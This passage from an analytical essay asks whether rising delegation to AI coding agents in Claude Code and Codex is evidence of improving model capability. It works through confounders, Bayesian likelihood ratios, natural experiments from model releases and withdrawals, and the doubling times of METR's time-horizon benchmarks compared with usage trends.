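Companies may also train their models on the kinds of task that users bring. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) says that METR's Claude Code sample came only from consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. OpenAI's sample of Codex requests had a similar restriction. These users had therefore permitted training on their data, but it is conjecture that such training caused much of the measured improvement. If it did, the improvement would still be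 real for those users, but it might overstate the gains for a bank or a hospital that keeps its data private.

Both kinds of evidence also come mostly from software work. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, has driven gains in coding and mathematics because computers can check the answers. It is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction. METR's time horizons and the measures taken from coding agents' records could therefore rise together while models improved much less at work that is hard to check.

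Finally, users may delegate larger jobs because they have read about a new model's benchmark scores. This is plausible, but the usage studies can't confirm it because they don't record what users had read. If so, usage in the first few weeks after a release partly reflects the benchmark results. Later usage is more informative, because by then users have seen the model's work for themselves.

### How far a rising trend should change anyone's mind

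Suppose someone considers it equally likely that models did or didn't become substantially better at the work people bring them. Evidence changes the odds as follows:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if models improved ÷ chance of the evidence if they didn't)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose delegation had a 0.9 chance of rising generally if models had improved, and a 0.6 chance if they hadn't, since users were gaining practice and products were changing. The ratio is 1.5, so even odds that models had improved become 1.5 to 1, or a 60% probability.

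Now suppose the same people, using the same harness, start to delegate larger jobs after a model change. If the chance of this was 0.8 with a better model and 0.2 otherwise, the likelihood ratio is 4, which raises a 50% probability that the model is better to 80%. This result is slightly less likely to appear when models improve, but it is much stronger evidence of improvement because little else would produce it.

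These probabilities are illustrative, and the conclusion depends mostly on how likely the trend was without better models. If a general rise in delegation had a 0.8 chance of happening anyway, it would move even odds only to 53%. Someone already 95% sure from benchmarks would move only to 96.6%, even with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. A general usage trend is therefore most useful to people who doubt that benchmark gains carry over to real work.

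If a rise in delegation is evidence that models have improved, the absence of a rise is evidence that they haven't. Under the probabilities above, delegation had a 0.1 chance of not rising with better models and a 0.4 chance without them, so a flat or falling trend would lower the probability of improvement from 50% to 20%. Yet when the directive share on Claude.ai fell in the autumn of 2025, it would have been strange to conclude that Claude had probably not improved. If that fall was weak evidence against improvement, the chance of the share rising with better models was lower than 0.9, and the earlier rise was weaker evidence for improvement than that figure implies.

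Usage trends are not independent evidence that models improved, because a single other cause can produce several of them. In Claude Code, longer turns, more tool calls and more expensive sessions could all come from one new feature, or from one group of users gaining experience. This limits how much many weak trends add together. If five trends were each 1.5 times as likely to appear when models had improved as when they had not, they would multiply the odds of improvement by 7.6 and take even odds to 88%, but only if the trends were independent given whether the models improved.

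In the extreme case, a shared cause makes all five trends rise together or not at all, and five rises are no stronger evidence than one. In a milder case, once turns have lengthened, session values have a 0.95 chance of rising if models improved and a 0.9 chance if they didn't. The rise in session values is then only 1.06 times as likely if models improved as if they didn't, and the two rises together raise a 50% probability that models improved to 61%.

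### Whether users respond to better models

Delegation is weak evidence of capability if users don't notice which models are better. In February 2026, Anthropic found that people used Opus, its most capable model class at the time, more often for higher-wage tasks. For every extra $10 in a task's hourly wage, Opus's share of use rose by 1.5 percentage points on Claude.ai and 2.8 points in API traffic.

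The API figure is the better evidence because API customers pay more per token for Opus, and many have a financial reason to check whether a cheaper model would do. On Claude.ai, the pattern may partly reflect who pays for a subscription. Among paying users, who can choose any model class, Opus handled 55% of computing tasks and 45% of educational ones. It handled only 34% of software developers' tasks in the comparison by wage, so that comparison probably includes free users too. If subscribers bring more professional work and free users have less access to Opus, its share would rise with wages even if nobody matched the model to the task.

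People may also choose Opus because Anthropic describes it as its best model. OpenAI's researchers have more experience on which to base a preference. In an internal survey, 27 of 28 said they would rather work with the latest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). The question was hypothetical and the respondents work for the company that makes the model, but such a lopsided result suggests that they see a large improvement.

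Both findings compare models at a single point in time, so they don't show that people delegate larger jobs because a better model has become available. They do show that at least some users distinguish between models, which is necessary for usage to reflect capability.

### Releases and withdrawals as experiments

A staggered rollout, in which some customers get a new model a month before others, would help separate the model's effect on usage from the effects of users' growing practice, the time of year and changes in the harness.

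The closest published attempt is METR's study in the Anthropic pilot. Anthropic drew about 250,000 Claude Code conversations from April and May 2026, a period that included a model release, so that METR could compare usage before and after the release. METR preliminarily found that newer models save users significantly more time than older ones. It compared the time people took with each model to Claude's estimate of how long the task would have taken without AI. To check the estimates, METR also ran them on tasks from an earlier study of developers and found that they correlated with the known completion times.

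This is more informative than a general usage trend, but people chose when to switch models. Those who switched in the new model's first week may have been more skilled or had different work. Some of the saving could also come from the new model generating text faster. The pilot also doesn't follow individuals. Anthropic draws a separate random sample for each study, and says it would have to revisit its privacy rules to support research that tracks people over time.

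Laboratories' own employees offer another possible comparison, because they often get new models first. Anthropic's staff were using unreleased models in 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). If staff began to delegate larger jobs when they got such a model, and customers did so only after its release, the model would be a likely cause. Anthropic hasn't published this comparison. It informally asked staff how much faster they worked, and the average answer was about 12 times with the most capable internal model, double the figure for an earlier one. METR considered these answers very weak evidence because staff put little effort into them.

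Temporarily withdrawing a model would also be a useful test, because it reverses the change. Customers lost access to Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, for about 18 days in 2026. If its users had delegated smaller jobs during the gap and larger ones again afterwards, while users of other models carried on as before, growing experience would be unlikely to explain the difference. But Anthropic's Claude Code study ends in April and the pilot's data in May, both too early to cover the gap. The results could also mislead, because people might save their largest jobs until the model returned or take them to a competitor.

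### Records from outside the two laboratories

Other organisations hold records that could confirm or contradict those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Google has published success rates for its internal research tasks, but Naam notes that they cover only one period, so they don't show a trend.

OpenRouter, which passes requests to models from many companies, has published a study of token use on its service. Its records can show customers switching between rival models, which no single laboratory's records can show. But token counts measure delegated work as poorly here as they do for Codex.

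Anyone can inspect public code repositories. According to a figure Anthropic cites, the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity more than doubled between late 2025 and June 2026. This shows that agent use spread, but not how much work agents did, because a project counts even if an agent only fixed one typo. Datasets such as SWE-chat also include the sessions that produced the code, but only from developers who volunteer their logs.

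Anthropic's pilot gave outside researchers a view closer to the laboratories' own. Anthropic could review their work only for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, and the researchers could publish unwelcome findings. Anthropic also released the aggregate data. It redacted or removed 1.8% of the categories in METR's study, covering about 3% of conversations, which is too little to change most averages.

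The researchers were still not fully independent. Anthropic chose partners it already knew and paid for the analysis, and Claude labelled every conversation. The researchers tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, where they could check Claude's answers against the text. But WildChat contains more casual use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked there produced misleading categories in the real data. Anthropic removed one question from the Oxford group's results for this reason. The sample also left out business and API customers, who probably delegate some of the largest jobs.

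### Comparing the speed of the trends

If delegation and benchmark performance grew at the same rate, one might seem to be driving the other. The table converts several of the published changes into doubling times, assuming steady exponential growth between the first and last figures.

| Measure | Published change | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% time horizon | Models released since 2023 | 4.3 months |
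| Longest Claude Code turns | About 25 to 45 minutes, October 2025 to January 2026 | 3.5 months |
| Longest run of tool calls, Anthropic staff | 9.8 to 21.2, February to August 2025 | 5.4 months |
| Codex users with a day-long request | 2.1% to 25.6%, December 2025 to May 2026 | 1.4 months |
| Average value of a Claude Code session | Up 27%, October 2025 to April 2026 | 17 months |
| Median Claude Code turn | Little change | None |

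An analyst could use the longest turns to argue that delegation keeps pace with capability, or session value to argue that it lags far behind. The share of Codex users with a day-long request can't double twice more, because it would exceed 100%.

The benchmark rate also depends on the tasks used to measure it. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, its estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The models were the same, but estimates for some older ones went down and those for some newer ones went up.

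Equal multiples of the time horizon may not represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people need for a task. Fithian found that tasks taking people between about two and 30 minutes hardly get harder for AI as they get longer. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A usage series that doubled every four months throughout would match the growth of the horizon but not the underlying progress.

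Epoch's index is in points, so comparing it with a doubling time requires a conversion. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to a doubling of the 80% time horizon. Epoch estimates that its index has grown by 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version has grown by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 130 days, almost exactly METR's figure. But the rule was derived from the same models that METR tested, which partly explains the agreement.

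The choice of success threshold can change how fast the time horizon appears to grow, even within one set of usage data. From March to October 2026, OpenAI's estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks worth two to four hours of human work, and from 13% to 35% on tasks worth four to eight. Treating these as tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours and fitting METR's formula gives a 50% horizon that grew from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months. In the same fit, the 80% horizon grew only from about 13 minutes to 16, a doubling time of about 19 months. Success improved a lot on long tasks, but the fitted curve also became flatter, so it implies much less improvement on short ones.

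The 80% estimates are rough because they lie far outside the range of the four figures. Naam also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so neither rate measures the models alone.

It is also hard to tell whether delegation began growing faster when capability did. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability metrics and attributes that acceleration to reasoning models. METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic's Claude Code study begins that month, so it has no earlier period to compare the growth in delegation with.

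The gap between predicted and observed task lengths is more informative than any match between their growth rates. At 80% success, Naam calculates that the task length predicted from Epoch's index and METR's chart is 33 times what he finds in OpenAI's records and 41 times what he finds in Google's. METR's slower human timings account for part of this gap, but users' choice of tasks should narrow it. METR found that on tasks of roughly 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. People who have learned which tasks it fails can avoid them, so models should succeed more often in real use than a benchmark predicts. If Naam's figures are even roughly right, the benchmarks overstate how well models do this kind of research work, which benchmark scores alone could not have shown.
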